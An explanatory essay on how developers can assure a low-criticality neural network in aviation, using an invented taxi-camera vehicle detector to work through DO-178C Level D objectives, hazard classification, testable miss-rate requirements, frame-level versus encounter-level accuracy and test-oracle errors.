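# Assuring low-criticality neural-network components by testing their outputs

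## Assurance levels, neural networks and the three kinds of evidence

In safety engineering, assurance is the planned work that gives justified confidence that a component meets its requirements. Safety industries grade components by the harm their failure could cause, and this grade, or assurance level, sets how much evidence a developer must produce. For example, the developer of an aircraft's flight-control computer, whose failure may kill everyone on board, must give the regulator far more evidence than the developer of a cabin reading light, whose failure annoys one passenger.

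Neural networks fit badly into this system because they learn their behaviour from examples and consist of millions of numbers rather than readable instructions. Where a network's failure would cause little harm, its developer may want to leave the numbers unexplained and show only that the outputs are right often enough. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) argue in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that a developer can satisfy existing aviation standards with a neural network, provided that its failure would have only a minor effect on safety.

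### Failure categories and levels in aviation

Aviation has an unusually explicit scale. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, sorts failures into five categories by the severity of their effects. It sets a target rate for most categories, with lower rates for more severe effects. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, gives each category a letter, from Level A to Level E.

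| Failure condition | Typical effect | Target, average probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins; possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
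| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |

The targets rest on accident history and a good deal of judgement. The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), which covers small aeroplanes, shows the calculation. Light single-engine aircraft had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁵ per hour. The agency assumed that an aeroplane has about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, so the limit for each is 10⁻⁶. For commuter aircraft the limit is 10⁻⁹, and the level for the primary system rises from C to A. In all the aircraft classes, minor failures must have a probability below 10⁻³ per hour and are assigned Level D.

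The FAA does not require anyone to demonstrate that last figure for a minor failure in a large aircraft, and regards current products as meeting it if their makers follow commonly accepted industry practice. The table contains no measurable accuracy requirement for a Level D component, so a developer who wants one has to derive it from the job the component does.

Assurance levels are needed alongside failure rates because rates suit parts that wear out at random, whereas a design mistake is present from the first day and has an effect whenever the right circumstances arise. The FAA explains that engineers traditionally caught such mistakes in simple systems by exhaustive testing and direct inspection. In complex systems, either the states cannot all be listed or there would be too many tests to run, so applicants rely on a disciplined development process whose rigour depends on the severity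 of the possible effects. Level D for a piece of software therefore indicates how much work was done to prevent and find mistakes, not a measured failure rate.

### SIL and ASIL

Other industries have their own scales. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 (the least demanding) to SIL 4. Safety integrity is the probability that a safety system performs its function when needed. Both random hardware failures and systematic failures, such as software errors, reduce it (IEC, 2022). According to *Control systems*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, engineers rate a system needed no more than once a year by its probability of failure on demand, and one needed more often by its failures per hour. For the rarely used kind, SIL 1 allows between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100, and SIL 4 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000,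 according to the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs.

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which defines automotive safety integrity levels from ASIL A to ASIL D. They assign a level based on how badly a malfunction could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where that could happen, and how easily the driver could keep control.

For convenience, this section groups Level D, SIL 1 and ASIL A together, and uses "low criticality" for a component around these grades, one whose failure slightly reduces safety margins. The grades correspond only roughly, so evidence that satisfied an assessor on one scale may well fall short on another. Level A is the most demanding grade in aviation, whereas ASIL A is the least demanding in cars. More importantly, the grades are defined by different things. A contributor to an expert mailing list, in the thread *EUROCAE document 039/ ED-80*, describes a SIL as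 a reliability condition, while an aviation level reflects the severity of a failure of the equipment. The permitted failure rates also differ. A SIL 1 function in continuous use may fail dangerously at most about once in 100,000 hours, a limit a hundred times stricter than the aviation target for a minor failure. Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, warns that the automotive and aviation levels are not equivalent for code coverage.

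### The taxi camera and its neural network

The taxi camera, an invented example, is an on-board camera that watches the ground ahead while an aircraft taxis. A neural network examines the pictures, and the pilots receive a warning when it detects a ground vehicle. They must still look out of the window exactly as they would without the camera. The camera may miss at most 1 vehicle encounter in 100, and the developers must show this at 95% confidence, which means that a network with a higher miss rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test.

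The example is plausible, since Dmitriev and colleagues list research on camera networks that detect runway debris and on others that read airport signs to help prevent aircraft from straying onto runways. The safety rules still apply on the ground, because the FAA counts taxiing as operation and asks applicants to consider ground crew near the aircraft as well as the people inside. The camera's developers propose Level D because they judge that a missed warning leaves alert pilots only slightly worse off, and they will need to defend that judgement separately.

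A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. The taxi camera's network takes in the brightness and colour of each pixel and gives out a score for the presence of a vehicle. Between the two lie layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight w, adds the products and a further constant b, and passes the result on if it is positive:

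output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The units of one layer feed the next. The arithmetic is not specific to vehicles, so what the network can do with a picture of a fuel truck depends on the values of the weights.

A training algorithm sets those values. The developers first collect training data, here pictures of taxiways that people have labelled as containing a vehicle or not. The algorithm runs the network on the pictures, computes how far the scores are from the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. The developers then measure performance on test data. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the European space industry's standards body, stresses that the test data must be independent of the training data. A network with millions of weights can fit accidental details of its training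 pictures, and its performance on them then overstates how well it will do on new ones.

After training, the developers can fix the weights permanently. The resulting frozen model computes the same function throughout its service. Dmitriev and colleagues restrict their analysis to frozen networks, and the taxi camera has one too. If the weights kept changing in service, earlier test results would describe a different network from the one in use.

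### How engineers assure ordinary software from the inside

Besides testing conventional safety software, developers have to account for the code itself, and they have two main tools for this.

One kind of evidence is traceability. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes how engineers write requirements at three levels of detail: system requirements for the overall intent, high-level requirements that bring in the architecture and its safety implications, and low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They then link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. For example, if a horn must sound when the parking brake is on and the thrust levers are forward, a reviewer can trace that requirement to the line of code containing the two conditions, and trace the line back to the requirement. The reviewer will want to know why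 any line without a requirement is there.

The other is structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests exercise. The least strict level, statement coverage, requires every statement to run at least once. For the horn, one test with both conditions true is enough. Decision coverage requires each decision to come out both true and false, which takes a second test. The strictest level, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires proof that each condition can change the result independently. That takes three tests: both conditions true, only the brake on, and only the levers forward. Engineers derive their tests from the requirements first and measure coverage afterwards. Code that the tests don't reach indicates an unintended function, or a gap in the tests or the requirements.

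### Why both tools fail on a neural network

Traceability fails because no weight or identifiable group of weights corresponds to a particular requirement, such as the taxi camera's requirement to detect fuel trucks. The training algorithm set all the weights together, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map their values to particular functions.

Researchers have looked for other places to attach the links. Luettig and colleagues replace the low-level requirements with the training data, so that a requirement about fuel trucks leads to a requirement about pictures of fuel trucks, and then to the pictures. This is useful discipline, though they concede that a gap remains between the requirement and what the network does. Dmitriev and colleagues replace the low-level requirements with the trained network itself. The network is still as opaque as before, but this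 approach has a practical advantage because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply at Level D.

Full structural coverage does not show that a neural network has been thoroughly tested, because one test can achieve it. The program that runs a network is short and has hardly any branches, since it multiplies and adds in the same order whatever the picture shows. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a finding from the 2017 DeepXplore project that a single randomly picked test input achieved 100% code coverage. One photograph of an empty taxiway would exercise every line of the taxi camera's network code without showing how the network handles fuel trucks. According to Luettig and colleagues, measuring coverage by neurons instead of lines of code has not solved this problem.

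SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) assessed whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning and set out what a new standard would need. Five years later, the European regulator, EASA (2026), still told other aviation authorities that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by breaking down requirements, and that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it.

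### Output, internal and process evidence

With the two traditional tools gone, a developer can still gather evidence from three places.

Output evidence comes from running the component on inputs and checking its outputs, without looking inside. For the taxi camera, the developers run the network on recorded vehicle encounters and count the misses. Internal evidence comes from examining the network's weights, activations (the values its units produce for a given picture) or structure. An analyst might look for units that respond to vehicles and check whether they respond to anything else. Process evidence is the record of how people collected the data and trained, reviewed and controlled the network. It includes who labelled the pictures, at which airports and in what weather the cameras recorded them, and which version of the weights went into the aircraft.

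The three kinds of evidence differ in how they can reveal a fault. Suppose the network has learned to detect the flashing amber beacon on a vehicle's roof and ignores the vehicle underneath. If every vehicle in the test recordings has its beacon on, the miss count will be low despite the fault. An analyst who studies the activations may notice that they follow the beacon. A reviewer who reads the collection records may notice that all the recordings come from airports where beacons are compulsory, and can warn of the problem without running the network. The developers could also expose the fault by removing the beacons from the images and repeating the test. That would still be output evidence, because they would change only the input and examine only the output.

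In practice, output evidence always needs some process evidence to support it. A count of misses means little unless records show that the test recordings were kept out of the training data and that the labels are correct. The taxi camera's developers have to decide whether they can do without internal evidence, and how much process evidence they need to make the count believable.

Aviation has relied on output evidence before, for equipment whose accuracy varies with outside conditions. Luettig and colleagues point to the European rules for landing in low visibility, under which a test team that cannot record exact deviations can qualify a system by flying at least 46 successful approaches, at a 90% confidence level. However, the engineers behind a conventional landing system can also explain its design, which the taxi camera's developers cannot do.

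Luettig and colleagues suggest trying new assurance methods on applications that combine low criticality with high complexity. A vision network that only advises the pilots is one such application. They also point out that a test may show that a network recognises an object 98% of the time, but its developer still has to ensure that the other 2% does not compromise safety, and that this holds for data outside the test set.

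## Setting the criticality level and a testable requirement

To defend Level D for the taxi camera, its developers need a hazard assessment, then a requirement precise enough that the camera could fail a test of it. In EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, applicants likewise assess the hazards and assign the assurance level before they choose performance metrics. EASA wants the metrics to yield a probability for each safety-relevant failure, so the developers have to know the failures first. EASA (2026) has since consulted on a successor that extends the guidance to more automated systems.

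### The hazard assessment

*A Call for Functional Hazard Assessment* describes the usual method as relying mainly on expert judgement. Early in a project, engineers draw up a table of the system's functions, the phases of operation, the ways each function can fail, the effects of each failure, and anything that reduces those effects. They consider what the equipment does, not how it works, so the taxi camera's use of a neural network makes no difference at this stage.

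The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* uses the example of an aircraft slowing down when taxiing, landing or abandoning a take-off. For each phase, the analyst asks what happens if the aircraft cannot slow down, slows too little or slows when it shouldn't. Asking the same questions about the taxi camera identifies its first three failures: a missed vehicle, a late warning and a false warning. The fourth, silent loss, happens when the camera stops working without the pilots knowing.

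| Failure | Effect while the pilots are looking out | Proposed class |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | The pilots see the vehicle themselves and brake, as they would without a camera | Minor |
| Late warning | The pilots have usually reacted already, and the alert may distract them | Minor |
| False warning | The pilots look for a vehicle, find none and carry on | Minor |
| Silent loss | The pilots get no warnings until somebody notices the fault | Minor |

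The FAA describes a minor failure as one that calls only for crew actions "well within their capabilities". Seeing a fuel truck on a clear day and braking for it is such an action.

False warnings need more care than the table suggests. If a pilot brakes hard for a vehicle that isn't there, a standing cabin crew member may fall, and the FAA puts possible injuries in the major category. Developers can reduce this risk by designing the alert as a prompt to look rather than a command to stop.

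A fixed warning distance is a poor choice because the distance an aircraft needs to stop depends on its speed. If the pilots take 2 seconds to react and then brake at 2 metres per second squared, they need about 47 metres to stop from 20 knots and about 90 metres from 30 knots. A warning at 60 metres is therefore in time at 20 knots but too late at 30. The University of Malta's *Taxi Support Functions* describes a real stereo-camera system that instead triggers an alert when the time to collision falls below a threshold. That time depends on the speeds and paths of both the aircraft and the obstacle.

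A silent loss lasts longer than a single miss. A network that overlooks one truck may well detect the next, but a camera with a broken cable misses every vehicle. With a self-test and a fault light, the pilots would know about most silent losses and would then taxi without the aid.

### What would raise the level

The closest official precedent concerns cockpit traffic displays. Aircraft and some airport vehicles broadcast their positions by radio through a system called ADS-B, and a display can plot them on a map of the runways and taxiways. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval for ADS-B In Systems and Applications* (2015) classifies dangerously misleading information on such a map as a minor failure when the aircraft is on the ground below 80 knots and a major one above that speed. A later draft standard, the FAA's *Avionics Supporting Automatic Dependent Surveillance*, keeps the same division.

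This supports Level D for the taxi camera, since aircraft taxi far below 80 knots. One of EASA's examples limits taxi speed to 30 knots on straight stretches and 10 in turns. The precedent is not exact, because a map shows traffic continuously and the camera is silent until it detects something. Low speed also does not guarantee low harm. Cahill, Redmond and colleagues (2012) point out in *The design of a collision avoidance system for use by Pilots*, a study of an aid for ramps and taxiways, that ground collisions have serious safety and commercial consequences.

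The precedent would no longer apply if the camera stayed on during the take-off run. The FAA requires displays approved only for surface use to switch off above 80 knots and in the air, and the camera's developers could protect its classification by making it switch off in a similar way.

Low visibility could also raise the level. In fog that hides vehicles beyond 60 metres, pilots taxiing at 30 knots cannot stop in time once they see one, so avoiding it is no longer well within their capabilities. They could slow down, but may not if they trust the camera. The developers must either exclude such conditions from the approved use or argue for a higher level. Airlines may dislike the exclusion, because they will probably want the camera most in fog.

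A third change is to connect the camera to another system. Boeing is researching an automatic taxi system, which EASA uses as an example. It steers the aircraft and stops for obstacles, follows them or goes around them. If that system took its obstacle reports from the taxi camera and the camera missed a truck, the aircraft would keep moving until a pilot intervened. Under the FAA's draft rule for a similar case, when traffic equipment feeds a collision-avoidance system, any fault that harms the collision-avoidance system takes that system's classification. The camera's developers should therefore record who may use its output, because another team could raise the camera's level years later by connecting it to another system, even if the network's weights stay the same.

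### Whether pilots count as a safeguard

Every row of the hazard table relies on the pilots keeping a lookout. A common human-in-the-loop argument for a low criticality level is that the pilots are responsible for avoiding vehicles with or without the camera, so its failures do little harm.

The FAA's draft standard for traffic displays shows that the pilots' responsibility does not by itself determine the criticality level. It states that the equipment changes nobody's existing responsibility, and pilots in flight must still see and avoid other aircraft. Yet it classes misleading traffic information in flight as major, along with a conflict alert that fails to sound without any indication that it has failed. The classification is different on the taxiway, although the pilots' legal duty is the same there. The likely reason is that pilots in flight have less time to catch a mistake because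 of their speed, and a collision is far worse.

There is also evidence that pilots' lookout fails. The FAA drafted its new alerting requirements in response to mid-air collisions. After one of them, US accident investigators found that audible alerts can make traffic systems significantly more effective by drawing pilots' attention to an imminent threat. Lookout failures are a good reason to install a taxi camera, but they also make pilots an imperfect backstop when the camera fails.

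The camera may make the lookout worse, an effect psychologists call automation complacency. In laboratory experiments since the 1990s, people with a usually reliable alarm have tended to miss more of the events it failed to flag than people working without an alarm. EASA told Asia-Pacific aviation directors in September 2026 that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human in the loop is not enough alone. The agency's 2024 paper mentions complacency in an example where software listens to air traffic control and suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to check, but it does not quantify the risk.

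Some invented figures show how much depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that pilots without a camera fail to notice 1 vehicle in 1,000, that the camera misses 1 in 100, and that the pilots always respond to a warning. A vehicle goes unnoticed only if both camera and pilots miss it:

chance that nobody notices = camera's miss rate × pilots' miss rate when the camera is silent

If the pilots look out as well as before, and their misses are unrelated to the camera's, then pilots and camera together miss 1 vehicle in 100,000, a hundredfold improvement. If the pilots stop looking altogether, 1 in 100 is missed, which is ten times worse than having no camera. The camera breaks even if the pilots overlook 1 in 10 of the vehicles it misses.

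The hundredfold improvement is optimistic even for attentive pilots, because a dark tug at night is hard for both the pilots and the camera to see. In the worst case, the camera misses every vehicle that the pilots would overlook. It then brings no benefit, and any decline in the pilots' lookout makes taxiing more dangerous than it was without the camera.

A favourable average would still not prove that Level D is right, since the level depends on what happens when the camera fails. If the pilots' lookout has declined so far that they overlook 1 in 20 of the vehicles the camera misses, unnoticed vehicles are still half as common as they were without the camera. But each camera failure leaves the crew much less able to avoid a collision than an ordinary crew would be, which is hard to call a slight reduction in safety margins.

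The developers should therefore measure how well pilots keep looking out instead of assuming that they do. They could have pilots use the camera in a simulator until it became routine, then suppress some warnings and test whether these pilots notice the vehicles as soon as pilots who never had the camera. If the two groups perform about equally well in the conditions of intended use, Level D is defensible. A short trial may still underestimate the problem, because reliance on the camera can grow after release. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A flight-manual instruction to keep looking out does not show that it is.

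### When someone checks every output

In the same September 2026 paper, EASA discusses AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may need no qualification, the formal demonstration that it is fit for its use, if people or other systems fully and independently verify its outputs. If an organisation relies on the outputs in safety-related work without such checks, it should qualify the tool to a degree that matches the risk.

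The reasoning is that an error does no harm if someone always catches it before anyone acts on it. Checking everything a tool finds doesn't meet this condition if the tool can also miss things. Suppose the taxi camera's developers use a second network to search thousands of hours of airport recordings for vehicle encounters, and engineers watch every clip it finds. If the network misses dark vehicles, those vehicles will be absent from the test set and the camera's results will look too good. To verify the network fully, the engineers would also have to search the rest of the recordings, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

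The taxi camera does not qualify for this exemption. It is on-board equipment, not an organisation's tool, and the pilots cannot check all its outputs. They can check a warning by looking where it points. But the absence of a warning is also an output, and to check it they must search the whole scene continuously, as they would without a camera. Their check is also not independent if the absence of warnings has made them less watchful. The radio-frequency example comes closer to qualifying, because every suggestion appears in front of a pilot who must accept it before tuning the radio.

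### Wording the requirement

With the level provisionally at D, the developers can write the requirement. A testable version might read:

> While the aircraft taxis within the operating domain, the camera system fails to give a timely warning in at most 1 in 100 vehicle encounters, and gives at most 1 false warning per 10 flights. The developers show both limits are met at 95% confidence. Position records from the airport's vehicles determine which encounters took place.

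The operating domain is the set of stated conditions in which the camera is meant to work. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) follow EASA's guidance and set out a method for describing it at two levels. The first describes the whole system's conditions in operational terms, such as paved taxiways, day or night, speeds up to 30 knots and visibility above 1,000 metres. The second describes the conditions for the part that contains the network in finer detail, so that the developers can check whether their data cover them.

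For the camera, the second description would be of its images. If an image is 1,920 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees, a truck 2.5 metres wide covers about 40 pixels at 100 metres and about 20 at 200 metres. "Vehicles up to 200 metres away" therefore becomes "vehicles at least 20 pixels wide", and the developers can count how many of their images contain vehicles that small. Werner and colleagues ask for the distribution of each condition as well as its range. Knowing that the domain includes night taxiing is little help in estimating the expected miss rate unless the developers also know whether night accounts for 2% of taxiing or 40%. The operational profile describes how often each condition occurs.

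An encounter begins when a vehicle in or near the aircraft's path comes within warning range, and it ends at the last moment when a warning would still let the pilots stop. A later warning counts as a miss, as does no warning at all. This definition is deliberately strict. When a safety assessment is quantitative, EASA wants performance metrics to give a conservative estimate of how often each failure occurs.

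### What 99% frame accuracy can mean

Machine-learning teams often report the share of individual camera frames that a network classifies correctly. Suppose the camera takes 10 frames a second and a typical flight has 20 minutes of taxiing, with two 6-second encounters. That makes 12,000 frames per flight, of which 120, or 1%, contain a relevant vehicle.

If only 1% of frames contain vehicles, a network that never gives a warning has 99% frame accuracy but misses every encounter. The developers therefore need separate error rates for frames with and without vehicles.

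Even a 99% success rate on the vehicle frames alone does not determine how many encounters the network will miss. Suppose that one detection anywhere in an encounter is enough to trigger a warning. If the errors in its 60 frames were independent, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.01⁶⁰, or 10⁻¹²⁰. If the network detected a given vehicle in either every frame or none, the chance would be 1 in 100. Successive frames show the same truck in the same light, so the second case is likely to be much closer to reality, and a developer who multiplies frame error rates together will greatly underestimate the chance of missing an encounter.

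The share of encounters missed can also be worse than 1 in 100, because long encounters contribute more frames. Suppose that 90 of 100 encounters last 60 frames each and the other 10 last only 6, perhaps because a tug pulls out from behind a parked aircraft. A network that detects every vehicle in the long encounters and none in the short ones is right on 5,400 of 5,460 frames, or 98.9%. But it misses 10 encounters in 100, ten times the limit, and those are the encounters that give pilots the least time to react.

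The number of false warnings varies just as widely. An error rate of 1% on the 11,880 empty frames gives about 119 wrong frames per flight. If these frames are scattered and each sets off an alert, the pilots hear about six false warnings a minute and will soon switch the camera off. If they all come from one painted sign that stays in view for 12 seconds, the pilots hear only one false warning.

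Developers usually put a filter after the network to handle scattered errors. The filter might require five positive frames in a row before sounding the alert. This removes nearly all isolated false detections but delays each warning by about half a second, during which an aircraft at 20 knots travels 5 metres. The filter also does nothing about the painted sign. EASA asks applicants to analyse how such processing changes the failure probabilities, so the developers should test the network and filter together on continuous recordings. The requirements in one EASA example, a camera system that guides pilots to a runway, also apply to sequences of frames.

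Misses and false warnings need separate limits because developers can trade one for the other. Lowering the score threshold at which the network reports a vehicle reduces misses but increases false warnings. The network must therefore meet both limits at the threshold used in the aircraft.

Whether the limit of 1 false warning per 10 flights is strict enough also depends on how busy the airport is. With two encounters per flight, pilots would get about 20 genuine warnings for each false one. At a quiet airport with one encounter in ten flights, half the warnings would be false, and pilots might reasonably start to ignore them.

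### From encounters to flight hours

Aviation targets use flight hours, so an assessor may ask for the miss rate in that form:

misses per flight hour = misses per encounter × encounters per flight ÷ hours per flight

With two encounters per flight, the limit of 1 miss in 100 encounters is 0.01 misses per flight hour on a two-hour flight, 0.02 on a one-hour flight and 0.002 on a ten-hour flight. The camera is the same in all three cases and only the routes differ, so the encounter is a better unit for testing it than the flight hour.

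All three converted figures are above the FAA's guideline for minor failures, which is about 0.001 per flight hour. Applicants do not have to demonstrate that they meet it, but an assessor could object to a requirement that allows ten times as many failures. The developers could tighten the limit to 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, but would then need a test roughly ten times as large. Or they could argue that most misses have no effect because the pilots have already seen the vehicle. If that is true of 9 misses in 10, the rate of misses that have an effect on a two-hour flight falls to 0.001 per hour. But this argument again relies on the pilots' lookout, so its strength depends on the simulator evidence.

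### The test oracle and its errors

To count misses, the developers need a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is correct. The obvious one is to have a person watch the recordings and mark the vehicles, but with a limit of 1 in 100, even rare human mistakes matter.

Suppose the camera misses 8 of 1,000 encounters, which is within the limit. If the labellers also mark 5 encounters where there was no vehicle, the camera correctly reports nothing, but the test counts these as 5 more misses. The measured miss rate is then about 1.3%, and a camera that meets the requirement fails the test.

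The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it can make a bad camera appear to meet the limit. If the labellers overlook 5 dark vehicles that the camera also missed, those encounters are not counted, and the measured rate is 0.8% when the true rate is about 1.3%. The labellers use the same pictures as the camera, so they are likely to overlook some of the same vehicles.

EASA lists noisy labels among the sources of uncertainty that applicants must assess, and wants them to allow for it without compromising safety. In its runway-guidance example, the developers used a standard inspection procedure to check the quality of the human labels. For the taxi camera, satellite-navigation recorders on the airport's vehicles would be a better oracle because they work equally well in the dark. Their data would also contain errors, such as a position that is several metres off or a visiting vehicle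 that is missing because it has no recorder, and the developers should estimate these errors before the test.

When correcting the oracle's mistakes, the developers should not re-examine only the apparent misses, even though these are few and each one hurts the result. Doing so would correct cases where the oracle wrongly reported a vehicle but not cases where both the oracle and the camera overlooked one, so every correction would lower the measured miss rate. To find the overlooked vehicles, the developers also have to re-examine a random sample of the recordings in which neither the camera nor the oracle reported a vehicle.

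## What aviation standards require at the lowest levels

Now that the taxi camera has a provisional Level D and a testable requirement, its developers can look up what evidence the regulator will expect. DO-178C, the software standard, applies to the camera today, although it dates from 2011 and was not written with neural networks in mind. Regulators and industry committees are preparing rules specifically for machine learning, but as of December 2026 these are still proposals, drafts and non-binding guidance.

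DO-178C lists objectives, such as having high-level requirements, and developers choose their own activities to meet them. Fewer objectives apply at lower levels. Dmitriev and colleagues went through the Level D objectives and found that a frozen network can meet all of them if the developers fit the network into the standard in a particular way.

### How a network fits into DO-178C

A network's weights come from training rather than from low-level requirements, so developers have to decide where training belongs in the usual sequence from requirements to code. Dmitriev and colleagues place it in system engineering, before the software process begins. The software team then receives a trained network and uses its arithmetic, including the weights, as the low-level requirements. The programmers only have to write code that performs this arithmetic correctly. They may also need a few conventional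 low-level requirements, such as those for the matrix multiplication library.

This arrangement copies model-based development, an established practice in which engineers describe a control function in a diagram that a computer can simulate, and programmers work from that diagram. DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, contains an example. Engineers can run a network on test data before any flight code exists, just as they can with a diagram. But nobody can explain every weight in a network the way an engineer can explain every box in a diagram they drew.

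The requirements that guided the training, such as the limit of 1 miss in 100 encounters, count as both system requirements and high-level software requirements. They are written in ordinary sentences that a reviewer can check. The table shows how this affects the main technical objectives.

| DO-178C objective | Applies at | Result for the taxi camera's network |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements exist and are accurate and consistent | A to D | Engineers write and review them as text |
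| The safety team knows about derived requirements | A to D | Engineers report them as usual |
| A software architecture exists | A to D | The network counts as a single component |
| The executable program meets the high-level requirements | A to D | Engineers run requirements-based tests |
| The program copes with abnormal conditions | A to D | Engineers run robustness tests |
| The program works on the aircraft's computer | A to D | Engineers test it on that computer |
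| The tests cover every high-level requirement | A to D | A reviewer compares the two lists |
| Low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable | A to C | Nobody can review the weights for this |
| The tests cover every low-level requirement | A to C | Nobody can say what the weights require |
| The tests cover the code's structure | A to C | One photograph is enough, so the result is uninformative |

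In a requirements-based test, the developers play recorded vehicle encounters through the finished program and compare its warnings with the limits. In a robustness test, they give the program inputs it should not normally receive, such as a black image, a frame that arrives late or a view through a lens smeared with de-icing fluid. They check that it responds as the requirements specify, perhaps by switching on the fault light.

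A derived requirement comes from a design choice rather than from a higher-level requirement. For example, the developers might shrink each image from 1,920 pixels wide to 640 so that the network runs faster. A truck at 200 metres is then about 7 pixels wide instead of 20. This could make distant trucks undetectable, so even at Level D the developers must tell the engineers responsible for the hazard assessment about the change.

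The developers also have to meet objectives for planning, configuration management and quality assurance. Dmitriev and colleagues expect little difficulty in meeting these at any level, because the objectives do not depend on the technology, though image collections are much larger than the files that configuration managers usually handle.

### What fails at Level C

The objectives for low-level requirements begin to apply at Level C. The taxi camera's developers have declared the weights to be low-level requirements, so they have to verify the weights, trace them to higher-level requirements and show that the tests cover them.

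DO-331 helps with part of this because it lets engineers verify a diagram by simulation. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that running a network on test data can likewise count towards most of the verification objectives. The developers would also have to show that the test data are correct and complete. But running the network does not show which weights implement which requirement, so developers still cannot establish traceability or test coverage of the low-level requirements. They can achieve structural coverage, but it has almost no value.

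Developers who move from Level D to Level C therefore have to replace their whole compliance argument, not just run extra tests. This would happen if an assessor decided that use in fog makes a missed vehicle a major failure.

### Weak points in the Level D argument

One Level D objective would defeat the argument if it applied to a network's weights. Some aircraft programs read settings from a separate file, which changes what the program does without changing its executable code. DO-178C calls this a parameter data item file, and developers must show that it is correct and complete by verifying all the behaviour that results from its contents. A file of weights seems to fit this description perfectly, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider such verification impossible for a large network, so they do not treat the weights as a parameter data item file.

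An assessor could object that storing the weights in a different place changes neither their values nor the calculations. The taxi camera's developers should settle this question with the regulator before they design the software. Compiling the weights into the program strengthens their case. They then have to test each retrained network again as a new program, but they should do that anyway.

Merging the system requirements with the high-level software requirements also has a drawback. DO-178C requires engineers to show that the software requirements comply with the system requirements, and Dmitriev and colleagues count this as satisfied automatically because the two are the same. In an ordinary project, engineers comparing the two documents might notice that somebody forgot to copy the visibility limit from one to the other. With only one document, they have to find a missing limit in some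 other way.

The developers must also make a case for certifying the computer that runs the network. DO-254, the corresponding standard for electronic hardware, does not require traceability of low-level requirements at Level D, so developers who build a custom chip for the network don't have to trace those requirements either. If the camera uses a graphics processor, they have less guidance, because the European guidance on these chips covers only cockpit displays. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest treating graphics processors like ordinary microprocessors, but warn that processors with many cores are hard to certify whatever software they run.

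### The parity argument

At Level D, DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements, source code or code coverage, even for conventional software. A regulator may therefore approve a hand-written program whose code no outsider has read. If testing the finished program is enough in that case, it seems arbitrary to demand an explanation of a neural network whose failure would do no more harm.

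This parity argument works well against the view that black boxes should not be used in aircraft. *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls for AI systems to meet the same standards as any other system and considers black boxes unsuitable for uses such as on-board equipment. These two demands conflict at Level D, where the standard for any other system does not require anyone to examine the software's internal workings.

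The best reply is that people still wrote the ordinary program from requirements, whether or not anyone checked their work. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), aviation's draft machine-learning standard, contrasts conventional software, which people design for other people who can audit it and trace it to what it is supposed to do, with neural networks, whose detailed design a machine produces.

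This affects how far a test result applies to untested conditions. If a hand-written program sounds a horn correctly at 5 knots and at 25, it will very probably do so at 15, because a programmer has no reason to write an exception for that speed. A network that detects a white truck at 50 metres and at 150 may still miss it at 100 if the truck is in front of a white hangar there, and the developers would not know about this exception because they did not write it.

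When a conventional program fails, engineers can find the faulty line and work out all the situations in which it causes trouble, even if nobody had reviewed the code before. If the taxi camera misses a truck, its developers can retrain the neural network and test it again, but they may never learn which other trucks it would have missed for the same reason.

I would not conclude from this that a Level D network needs internal evidence.

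An assessor learns much less about a neural network from the handful of tests that would be enough for a conventional Level D program. It is fair to ask the network's developers for more tests and for records of the training data, because they cannot rely on a programmer having worked from the requirement. This is true even though the possible harm is still minor and some hand-written image-processing software, full of thresholds that engineers tuned by trial and error, is no easier to predict.

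### Meeting the objectives without showing safety

Dmitriev and colleagues show that developers can meet the Level D objectives with a network. This does not establish that the network is safe, because a careless team could meet the objectives with an unsafe one.

Suppose the taxi camera's only performance requirement were "the camera shall warn the pilots of vehicles ahead". The developers test it on ten recorded encounters, and it warns the pilots in all ten. They now have a high-level requirement, a test that covers it and a program that passes. But a network that misses 1 encounter in 10, ten times the intended limit, would pass this test 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

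DO-178C sets no minimum number of test encounters and no confidence level. This is sensible for conventional software, because engineers can divide the inputs into ranges that the program treats alike and test a few values from each. Nobody knows how to do this for a network that takes pictures of taxiways as input. The requirement itself therefore has to rule out inadequate testing, which is why the camera's developers included the 1-in-100 limit and the 95% confidence level in it. Ten encounters are too few to satisfy the objective under that requirement.

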